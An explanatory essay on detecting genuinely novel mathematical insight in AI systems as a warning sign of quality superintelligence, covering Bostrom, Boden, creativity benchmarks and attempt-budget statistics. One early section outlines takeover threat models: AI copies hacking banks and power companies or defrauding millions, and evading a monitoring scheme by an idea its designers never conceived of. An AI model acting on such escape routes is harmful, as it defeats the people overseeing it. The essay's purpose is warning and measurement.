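# Measuring genuinely novel insight in AI systems as a warning sign of quality superintelligence

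## What is quality superintelligence, and why look for novel insight?

Quality superintelligence is a kind of mind that works at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). As far as anyone knows, no such mind exists. One proposal for giving the rest of the world advance warning if AI developers are on the way to building one is to watch AI systems for novel insight, mainly in research mathematics and the sciences. This works only if someone can distinguish a new idea from the product of a fast search or an idea the system picked up elsewhere.

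### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, 2021). Chapter 3 of his book distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces their definitions word for word. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

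Speed superintelligence is the easiest form to picture. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 billion cycles a second, seven orders of magnitude faster. For collective superintelligence, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with so many people that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins are alive at the same time if one person in ten billion is that gifted. Companies are the closest existing thing to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, although Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group.

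*Superintelligence 5*, the post that opened an online reading group's 2014 session on the chapter, lists handicaps that a collective has and a single fast mind lacks: its members have to split the task into parts they can do side by side, and they lose time talking to each other. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. The post gives no such comparison for quality, because it is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean, and this is an immediate difficulty for anyone who wants to measure it.

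Bostrom explains quality mostly by comparison with animals. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short description of his book, gives the best-known version, which is that people owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He also points to people who function well in general but cannot recognise or hum a simple tune. These cases suggest to him that the brain has dedicated machinery for some tasks, and that a mind with machinery people lack might easily do things people find nearly impossible. The reading group's candidate is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a mental module for modelling what program code will do, which would let a programmer notice a bug about as readily as other people notice a face.

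The animal comparison makes a further step above the human level easy to imagine, but it doesn't give much evidence of how big that step could be. Much of the gap between a person and a chimpanzee may come from culture, which is a collective achievement and tells us little about the quality of one brain. Bostrom answers that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, without modern civilisation, still far outdo other animals. But such bands inherit what many earlier generations learned and passed on in language, as *Superintelligence 5* objects and Bostrom half concedes in a footnote.

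### What the form changes about the danger

In his essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a large increase in any of the three forms of superintelligence would matter a great deal. What an attack would look like, and which defences would work against it, would still depend on the form.

Bostrom argues in his book that an AI system could escape human control through six "superpowers". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) lists these as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A competent person could do much of this. Thousands of copies of an AI system with a good hacker's skills, all working at many times human speed, could probe every bank and power company at once, and copies with an ordinary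 fraudster's skills could talk to millions of victims. Only the volume of these attacks would be new, so defenders know roughly what to prepare for. They can ration computing power, limit how many requests a system may send, patch known flaws, and run enough monitors to keep up.

Other takeover scenarios depend on an idea that no human group would have reached, such as a weapon that works by an unsuspected mechanism, or a way to evade a monitoring scheme that the scheme's designers could not conceive of. Cryptography illustrates how defending against such ideas differs from defending against speed. Each bit added to a key doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key in turn, so a defender can offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's speed with about 20 more bits, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. But the extra bits may give no protection against an attacker who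 finds a mathematical shortcut through the cipher.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy face the same problem in their safety proposal. They would limit an AI system to no more operations per second than a human brain performs, and would cut its memory too. These caps address speed, but they write that a capped system could still be qualitatively superintelligent, so they have to assume that separate limits in its software address quality.

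Bostrom thinks the division matters less in the long run. The three forms differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each can do by itself, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually build the others. A large group of fast human-level minds might develop a better kind of mind through research. The group might also become dangerous before then, and people who watched only for quality superintelligence could miss that danger.

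People disagree about how far such a group would get. One member of the reading group had counted significant advances per scientist and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on the way people organise science. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each experiment he could still publish was far harder than the last. The count was an unpublished draft and the graphene story is a single case, so neither is strong evidence. If poor organisation is the main limit, a well-run collective of ordinary minds could go a very long way. But if the problems have become harder, each added mind may contribute less, and a better mind would have an advantage that numbers cannot easily replace.

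### Is quality only speed?

The main objection to the category is that it may be empty. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that follows simple rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and as far as anyone knows such a machine can compute whatever any computer can. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can follow the same rules. Note 14 of Bostrom's book makes this point, and *Superintelligence 5* drew the conclusion that if people can in principle carry out any computation, a quality superintelligence seems to be just a radically faster human.

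The physicist David Deutsch makes a related but broader argument. In a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces, he responds to the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He says brains and computers are "already universal" in the range of computations they can perform. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full breadth of human ability, "have the same range". He also conjectures that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. If so, nothing could surpass us the way we surpass chimpanzees, by understanding things that we could not understand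 even in principle.

A computation that a person could do in principle may be impossible for them in practice. Someone who performed one elementary step per second, without sleeping, would need about 63 years to match the cycles that a 2-gigahertz processor completes in one second. Roman Yampolskiy writes in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that computers can run any algorithm a person uses, but that people cannot in practice emulate some of the algorithms computers run. Memory is a further obstacle. Readers who replied under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* pointed out that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person has, and that a limit on how much someone can hold in mind also limits which theories they can entertain. Deutsch can correctly answer that paper extends memory, but a clerk who worked through an alien mind's program on paper would get the answers and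 might understand none of them.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on speed or memory, is that following steps is easy compared with knowing which steps to follow. One participant in the 2014 discussion imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would have a fair idea of what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but no idea how to use the computer to get it. A person would do better with the same computer but would still get stuck wherever they couldn't think of an algorithm.

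Another participant described the difference precisely. More speed shortens every task by the same factor, while better thinking can drastically shorten one particular task. His example was dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A network of 100 points allows about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> different cuts. If a searcher tries every cut, becoming ten times faster lets it handle only about three more points in the same time. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a quick method that guarantees, on average, at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of links, where earlier quick methods guaranteed about half. Finding a cut guaranteed to be within 15 per cent of the best had been infeasible for large networks, and the new method made it routine on existing computers.

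The objection doesn't justify dropping the category. The danger from a mind depends on what it can do in months or years, and over such periods the right idea can be worth more than any available speed-up. But the objection does leave a real measurement problem, which the reading group also noticed. From outside, a system that searches through possible designs or theorems much faster can look just like one that thinks better. A useful test would have to hold speed and the number of attempts fixed, or at least measure them.

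### Why insight, and why mathematics

If quality lies in finding the procedure, the sign to look for is insight, here meaning an idea that makes a problem tractable and that routine application of known methods would not have supplied. How long able people had worked on a problem without the idea is a better sign of insight than how famous or important the result was. For example, a member of the reading group said that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing rivals around the world to find the structure of DNA, and that any of those rivals would have found it within a few months given the right tools. Historians may think that harsh.

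Novel insight is hard to confirm in philosophy because philosophers do not agree on how to check an answer. Philosophy might otherwise be a natural place to look, since Bostrom speculates that the human cortex is badly suited to it and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Checking is slow in medicine, where even a superintelligent drug developer would have to wait years to see what a drug does to patients. The pace of discovery would therefore depend as much on the trials as on the developer's thinking.

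Mathematics has neither problem. A proof is right or wrong, and mathematicians can check it without a laboratory. They can also hand much of the work to Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Earlier work is recorded in papers and books, which a sceptic can search for the supposedly new idea. The history of a problem is often recorded too. For example, mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, for well over a century before anyone could put it to an AI system.

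Most of these systems are language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts at a task and the training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Both facts complicate the case for mathematics. Because the training text includes so much of the literature, contamination is a constant risk: a test answer, or the key idea behind it, may have reached the model before or during the test. Trazzi and Yampolskiy are willing to call a system "qualitatively superintelligent" if it merely has all human knowledge available in an offline Wikipedia, but under the definition of insight above, retrieving a stored idea does not count as insight, however quickly the system does it.

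Another worry is that reinforcement learning could push a system's mathematical ability well ahead of its other abilities. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the attempts, which makes mathematics a good domain for training a system as well as for testing one. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A system with deep mathematical ideas but no particular gift for strategy or persuasion would also be a savant.

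Whether such a lopsided system is likely depends on what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using three different notions of it: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people do, a single quantity that can go up or down, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a single quantity, a new mathematical idea is also evidence of ability in hacking and manipulation, but if abilities are largely separate, it may be little evidence of ability outside mathematics. One reader of the essay replied that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning ability, and that nobody understands human reasoning well enough to rule this out.

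## What separates insight from recombination?

If an insight is an idea that routine use of known methods would not have produced, identifying one requires deciding what counts as routine. Almost every new idea contains older ideas, so finding them doesn't settle the question. Several tests for AI systems take their categories from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist and philosopher who studied creativity in people and computer programs.

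### Boden's distinctions

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody had it before. A child who notices unaided that the first few odd numbers always add up to a square has had a P-creative idea, and the first person ever to notice it had an H-creative one. Either kind can reveal ability. But it is hard to show that a known idea was new to a language model, because the model's training text may have contained it, a problem called contamination. An H-creative idea cannot have come straight from that text.

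She also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives an example that fits this type. It comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems that follow a fixed rule behave in the long run. In the 1950s, specialists could not tell whether two Bernoulli shifts, idealised models of endlessly repeated random trials, were essentially the same system. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy, which physicists used as a measure of disorder, and redefined it for these abstract systems. Shifts with different entropies cannot be the same. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss and a fair three-sided die about 1.58 bits per roll,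 so their shifts differ. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that Bernoulli shifts with equal entropy are essentially the same.

Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, to find out what its rules allow. The last book of Euclid's *Elements* does this for the regular solids. The rules are that every face is the same regular polygon and the same number of faces meet at each corner. Because the angles at a corner must add up to less than 360 degrees, only three, four or five triangles, three squares or three pentagons can meet there, so there are exactly five such solids.

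Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules. Boden's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. In mathematics, people tried for centuries to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. Its usual modern form says that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. Around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped the postulate and worked out a geometry with many parallels. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes this deepest form of creativity as having a thought that the thinker could not have had before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind.

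Transformation is the most dramatic of the three, but Boden doesn't treat the others as second-rate. She thinks the great majority of original scientists' work is exploration, and that even Francis Crick and James Watson spent most of their time on it. She also concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any change to a rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so a person has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

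### Does AI only recombine?

Every discovery recombines existing knowledge in a loose sense, so the common objection that an AI system only recombined what people already knew doesn't show that its discovery lacks insight. Kolmogorov and Sinai combined information theory with the study of dynamical systems, and the ring that Kekulé proposed for benzene was already a familiar shape. Bolyai and Lobachevsky got their geometry by replacing Euclid's parallel postulate with its negation. At the finest level, every proof that Lean accepts is a sequence of steps allowed by a small set of fixed rules, so recombination in this loose sense can't be used to distinguish the best work in mathematics from a homework exercise.

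Boden points out that a computer can produce new combinations of stored concepts "until kingdom come", but that the difficulty is producing and pruning them so that most are worth having. In 2009 she thought this made combinational creativity the hardest of the three types for AI, because programs lacked an ordinary adult's stock of knowledge. Language models have a very large stock of knowledge. In contrast to Boden's view, *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises more recent work as showing that language models combine ideas well but have difficulty with transformation.

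Gangloff defends a stricter version of the claim. He argues that current systems mostly recombine and search over known moves, and that if so, some discoveries are out of their reach however long they run. His evidence includes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. Almost all their headline results are constructions of a kind specified in the problem beforehand, such as a faster way to multiply matrices.

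He contrasts these with the work of Évariste Galois. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula using arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, but no one could explain which ones by listing examples. Galois introduced a concept that was not part of the original question. He associated each equation with a group, a collection of rearrangements of its solutions, and showed that the equation is solvable in this way exactly when its group has a certain structure.

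Gangloff says he infers the limit from a pattern of results and has not proved it. The inference seems weak in one important place. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for one type of object because their users supply a scorer for that type.

 

A language model that answers in ordinary prose has no such restriction. It can write any definition that words and symbols can express, including Galois's. Any barrier would lie in which definitions the model is likely to write and to recognise as useful, so whether a definition is "out of reach" would depend on how many attempts the model needs. Boden also describes a search that left its assigned type. A University of Sussex team used an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to develop electronic oscillators. One of the circuits turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer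 monitor. The result depended on accidents of the hardware and the room, and Boden doubts that anyone could reliably repeat it.

The claim that AI only recombines ideas becomes testable once it specifies how far apart the ideas were. A sceptic can search for earlier papers that apply one field to the other, and check whether people who worked on the problem knew both. For example, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an AI system used ideas from algebraic number theory in 2026 to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A sceptic could look for earlier uses of algebraic number theory on that problem. The history can show that two ideas were closer than they seemed. Claude Shannon had already recast entropy as a measure of information in 1948, so Kolmogorov and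 Sinai's step was smaller than the jump from physics to pure mathematics that Gangloff presents.

The number of candidate combinations matters as much. Suppose a proof depends on a series of choices, each with 100 plausible options. Three choices give a million possible series, so a system that makes a million attempts might well succeed by luck, but six choices give a trillion. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) discusses something similar, the length of the "hint sequence" that a proof needs. The contributor allows that AI systems may not yet find proofs that need a long one, but adds that people also find such proofs very difficult. The same contributor bets against a plateau in AI mathematics. More attempts do not always help. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) gave automated provers a budget twenty times larger on problems that need tailor-made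 structures, and the provers settled only another 0.6 per cent of them.

A sceptic can also claim that AI systems never do what Galois did, which was to introduce a concept that the problem requires but does not mention. Definitions are easy to write, so the test has to be whether the proof fails or becomes much longer without the new definition, and whether other people go on to use it. Kolmogorov and Sinai's entropy passes this test, and in 2010 Lewis Bowen extended it to a much wider class of systems and settled questions that the original version could not.

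This is also the part researchers know least how to measure. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), from a project that sets AI systems solved but unpublished research problems, says its organisers have no concrete proposals for testing whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Chen and Jiang (2026) note in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* that concrete objects are easier to verify than abstract concepts. This pushes test designers towards the kind of result that FunSearch already produces. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that year that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose "insightful definitions", according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), but there is no agreed way to check the prediction about definitions.

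### Attempts to put novelty into numbers

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's typology into a mathematics test. It uses 40 generators to produce problems at about the level of a hard American school competition, and pairs training problems with test problems that differ in one controlled way. In the exploratory tests, the problems get harder but the method stays the same. For example, a model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and then has to count them in a dodecagon. In the compositional tests, the model learns two skills separately and has to combine them. In the transformative tests, the practised method fails or becomes impractically long, and the model has to find another.

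Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems for each kind of test. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had trained on and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model often scored above 69 per cent on separate skills, but training barely improved its scores on problems that combined them. On the transformative tests, it often scored zero. Its score on one of these tests rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some easy variants. On another, where the untrained model had scored 70 per cent, training lowered the score by 30 points.

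These results come from a model that was small even by 2025 standards. The study ran its four leading models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, only on the tests of increasing difficulty, where their accuracy fell towards zero.

"Transformative" is also too strong a word for what these problems require. One problem is to solve x<sup>5</sup> + 10x<sup>3</sup> + 20x = 4. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t<sup>5</sup>, and Abraham de Moivre was solving equations of this form in the early eighteenth century. A model that finds this substitution has switched to a method that is new relative to its practice problems, which is P-creative at most. Sun and colleagues accept that targeted training data could fix many of the failures, so a later model might score high only because someone had taught it the tricks.

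Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a follow-up in programming, weakens the idea that training can only sharpen what a model already does. The researchers took a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, invented a new programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed all 128 attempts. They first rewarded it for partly correct programs and then only for fully correct ones. For about 450 training steps it almost never succeeded, and then its success rate jumped to 100 per cent. The model had learned a procedure it could not carry out before, although its trainers had chosen the puzzles and the rewards. Performance remained weakest on problems that needed an unconventional solution.

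CreativeMath, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, tests whether a model can solve a problem correctly in a different way from the solutions in its prompt. They collected 6,469 competition problems with 14,223 human solutions from a popular website, and tested ten models from 2024 on 400 of the problems. A solution counted as correct if all three language models acting as judges accepted it, and as different if a majority of them found it so. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a correct and different solution 67 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-4o, although 61 per cent of GPT-4o's solutions were correct. On average, about 95 per cent of the solutions that differed from those in the prompt also differed from every other human solution in the collection.

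Ye and colleagues take that last figure as a sign of real originality, but their criteria are too generous to show that. A solution counts as different if it is notably simpler or more complicated than the known ones. One problem asks for the largest power of 2 that divides 13<sup>4</sup> − 11<sup>4</sup>. One solution factors the expression into 48 × 290 to get the answer, 32. Calculating the full value, 13,920, and repeatedly halving it is a different method but requires no insight. The top-scoring model was also one of the three judges.

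The judges called 55 per cent of correct solutions different from the recorded ones in the easiest competition, and this share rose with difficulty to 79 per cent at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ye and colleagues suggest that difficult problems push models towards creativity. But the hardest competitions also have fewer recorded solutions per problem, which makes it easier for a solution to differ from all of them.

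*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, June 2026) is the broadest of these measures. It combines eight tasks, from listing unusual uses for a bottle to writing programs without certain common commands, and sorts 17 metrics into quality, novelty and diversity. Quality is whether an answer does its job, novelty is how far it departs from ordinary answers, and diversity is how much a model's answers vary. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first of 17 models, with 0.75 for quality, 0.62 for novelty and 0.73 for diversity on a scale from 0 to 1.

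Hou and colleagues found that their novelty metrics hardly agreed with one another. Models that did well on one quality metric tended to do well on the others, but two of the novelty metrics had a correlation of −0.25. They explain that novelty is always measured against something, and that their tasks variously use existing texts, known solutions or common associations. One metric gives a story a higher score for sharing few phrases with existing writing, so an old plot in new words can score well. The researchers left out scientific discovery because it lacks reliable automatic scoring, so their overall score is poor evidence about research ability.

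None of these three benchmark papers scores a model released after April 2025. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that by October 2026 there were claims of AI-generated breakthroughs on four of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Whether or not those claims hold up, nobody should quote the 2025 scores as limits on current systems.

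Ordinary benchmarks treat all correct proofs as equivalent, so *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces ProofRank, which compares them on measurable signs of quality. It found that each model largely keeps its own style even when prompted to use another. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports a distinctive AI style in proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, which are more than two thousand years old. A strange-looking proof is therefore weak evidence of a new idea. The same paper quotes an open letter in which 25 Fields Medallists called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight.

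### Criteria for insight

To tell whether a particular proof contains an insight, someone has to examine the proof and its history. An average score over hundreds of competition problems cannot show this. A claim of novel insight should meet the first three criteria below, and each additional one it meets makes luck or routine a less likely explanation.

1. Able people had tried to solve the problem with the relevant tools available, and had failed.
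2. Someone can state the key idea briefly, and solvers who failed without it succeed when they get it as a hint.
3. A search of the literature does not find the idea applied to this problem or a close relative, and the record of where it came from leads to the AI system, not to its users or prompts.
4. The idea connects fields that earlier work on the problem had not connected.
5. The system needed few attempts, counting the failures, compared with the number of equally plausible ideas it could have tried.
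6. The solution depends on a concept that the problem does not mention, and fails or becomes much longer without it.
7. Other people use the idea to solve other problems, which may take years to establish.

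## How can better thinking be told from more or faster thinking?

Even a proof that meets most of these criteria could come from a system that thinks no better than people do, but thinks much faster or runs as thousands of copies. One way to define the difference precisely is by what people could do with more time or more colleagues. Let S(n, t) be the chance that n human experts solve a given problem in time t. If some feasible n and t would give people about the same chance of success as the AI system had, its speed or the number of copies can explain the result. If S stays near zero however large n and t become, only better thinking can explain it.

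The definition needs the word "feasible" because the universality objection would otherwise apply again. Given unlimited time, people could check every possible proof in turn, and S would reach 1 for any theorem that has a proof. A sensible limit might be every specialist in the subject working on nothing else for a whole career.

Below that ceiling, S depends on how alike the experts are. If each has a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 99.3 per cent. But people in one field read the same papers and tend to have the same hunches. If they all start from the same wrong assumption, the 500th expert adds almost nothing, and S can stay low even when the missing idea is not especially deep.

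Almost nobody runs the comparison. It would mean paying experts to spend months or years on a problem that an AI system has already solved, while keeping the solution from them. Instead, people occasionally guess at the result. OpenAI shared a model's attempts at the first batch of First Proof problems in February 2026, and judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It added that an academic department with the right specialisms could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. If so, S is already high with n at a few dozen and t at one week, and the proofs are weak evidence of better-than-human thinking. But at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions, so OpenAI may have overestimated what a department could do in a week.

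### Signs that can stand in for the comparison

Without the comparison, people have to rely on indirect signs, such as how many experts have tried the problem and failed, how often the AI system succeeds in a single attempt, how much it gains from a larger attempt budget, and whether it worked serially or in parallel. The attempt budget is all the samples, parallel agents, computing time and money used on the problem, including on failed attempts.

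The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a mathematics benchmark, are ones that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. They vary in how many people have tried them and how long a solution might take, according to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site. A record of failed attempts gives a rough n and t, but it can't show that S would stay near zero. If 20 experts have each failed after a year's work, each could still have had about a 14 per cent chance of success, since 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. At that rate, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one of another 30 experts would solve the problem.

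An "open" label is even weaker evidence. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI, and then human experts, screened 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. The project classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and only five solutions seemed new. Nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open, let alone that anyone had worked hard on them.

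Experts' failure to solve a problem is also weaker evidence that it took better thinking if they all bet on the same answer. Thomas Bloom, one of nine mathematicians who wrote up a checked version of the unit distance disproof, listed four conditions a person would have had to meet to find it first, according to Live in the Future. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, decide to try to disprove what Erdős believed, think of carrying the original construction over to general number fields, and know enough class field theory (a technical part of number theory) to make it work. If, for illustration, one specialist in ten meets each condition and the conditions are independent, one in 10,000 meets all four. A field with a few hundred specialists would then probably never find the disproof, but a field a hundred times larger probably would.

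On those made-up numbers, the AI system did what a large enough crowd could have done. Bloom credits it with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a great deal of technical machinery. Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems "can play for longer" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Patience is closer to speed than to quality. Broad knowledge is harder to classify, because a committee whose members each know one part of the machinery may never combine them.

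### One attempt or 5,000

A headline that an AI system solved a problem leaves out how often it failed, so systems with very different success rates can get the same headline. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, given 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker, solves the problem with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3 per cent. A system that succeeds half the time needs only eight attempts to match it, since 1 − 0.5<sup>8</sup> is about 99.6 per cent.

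The difference shows as soon as the problem gets harder. Suppose a proof needs several hard steps in a row, each system has the same chance at every step as before, and the checker can judge only the finished proof. These are the attempts each would need for a 99.3 per cent chance:

| Hard steps in a row | Succeeds 1 time in 1,000 per step | Succeeds 1 time in 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 8 |
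| 2 | 5 million | 18 |
| 3 | 5 billion | 38 |

Most of this gap disappears if the checker can judge each step separately. The weaker system can make 5,000 attempts at the first step, keep the one that works and go on to the next, so it needs about 15,000 attempts for three steps. Lean makes this possible in mathematics whenever a person or the system itself can say what the intermediate steps should be. The insight may then lie in choosing those steps.

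It also matters whether the work was serial or parallel. A large group of people could match 5,000 independent attempts, but they could match one long chain of thought, in which each step depends on the last, only by taking more time. A success from serial work is therefore evidence against the number of attempts as the explanation, though speed could still explain it. Attempts also vary in length. One system may write a page and stop, while another tries and drops hundreds of ideas before it answers, and both would count as one attempt in a table of scores. Total computation per problem is therefore a fairer measure than the number of attempts.

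Developers can measure some of this by testing how often their models solve a problem with different amounts of computing, as OpenAI did after checking the unit distance proof. Those rates are more informative than the headline that a model solved the problem, but a developer that measures only that problem leaves out its system's failures on others.

It also helps to measure how success changes with a larger budget. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 per cent of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, beating the best system of the time, which solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. But the eight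 models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, which is the machine version of S staying near zero, at least up to that budget.

### Taking the checker away

The weaker and stronger systems look identical when a perfect checker picks out the right answer, but they differ widely when each has to choose which answer to submit. Suppose the weaker system gets about five right answers in 5,000 attempts, and uses a judge that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge accepts about 55 answers, of which 50 are wrong, so an accepted answer has a 9 per cent chance of being right. Extra attempts don't improve this figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. With the same judge, an accepted answer from the stronger system is right 99 per cent of the time.

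*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect in real programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. For some models, even the programs that passed the basic tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models couldn't catch up however many attempts they made. When the researchers added a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero if the penalty was larger than the value of a right program.

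Brown and colleagues found the same on mathematics problems. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems it got right at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. But when a majority vote or an automatic scoring model chose the final answer, the largest gain in the share answered correctly was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

In both experiments the researchers could check the answers and the system could not, and a test of quality should be set up the same way. When nobody knows the answer, experts have to assess what the system produces, and they can assess only a few answers and may make mistakes. OpenAI at first thought its model's proof of the second First Proof problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

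Mathematical work is easy to check, which makes mathematics a convenient place to look for insight but also means brute effort can pass for insight there. Tasks such as choosing which conjecture is worth proving, or which definition will turn out useful, would separate the two better because a system can't automatically filter out thousands of bad choices.

### Does training add reasoning or sharpen it?

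The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a base model, which has so far learned only from text. Some researchers think it teaches the model new ways to reason, while others think it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally, an effect they call sharpening.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For one problem with a success rate of p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the 99.3 per cent above is a pass@5,000. To estimate pass@k, researchers run N attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts from the N that contain no correct one.

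Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised pass@1 on held-out competition problems from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can solve. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's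 written solutions, raised scores above the base model's at every k.

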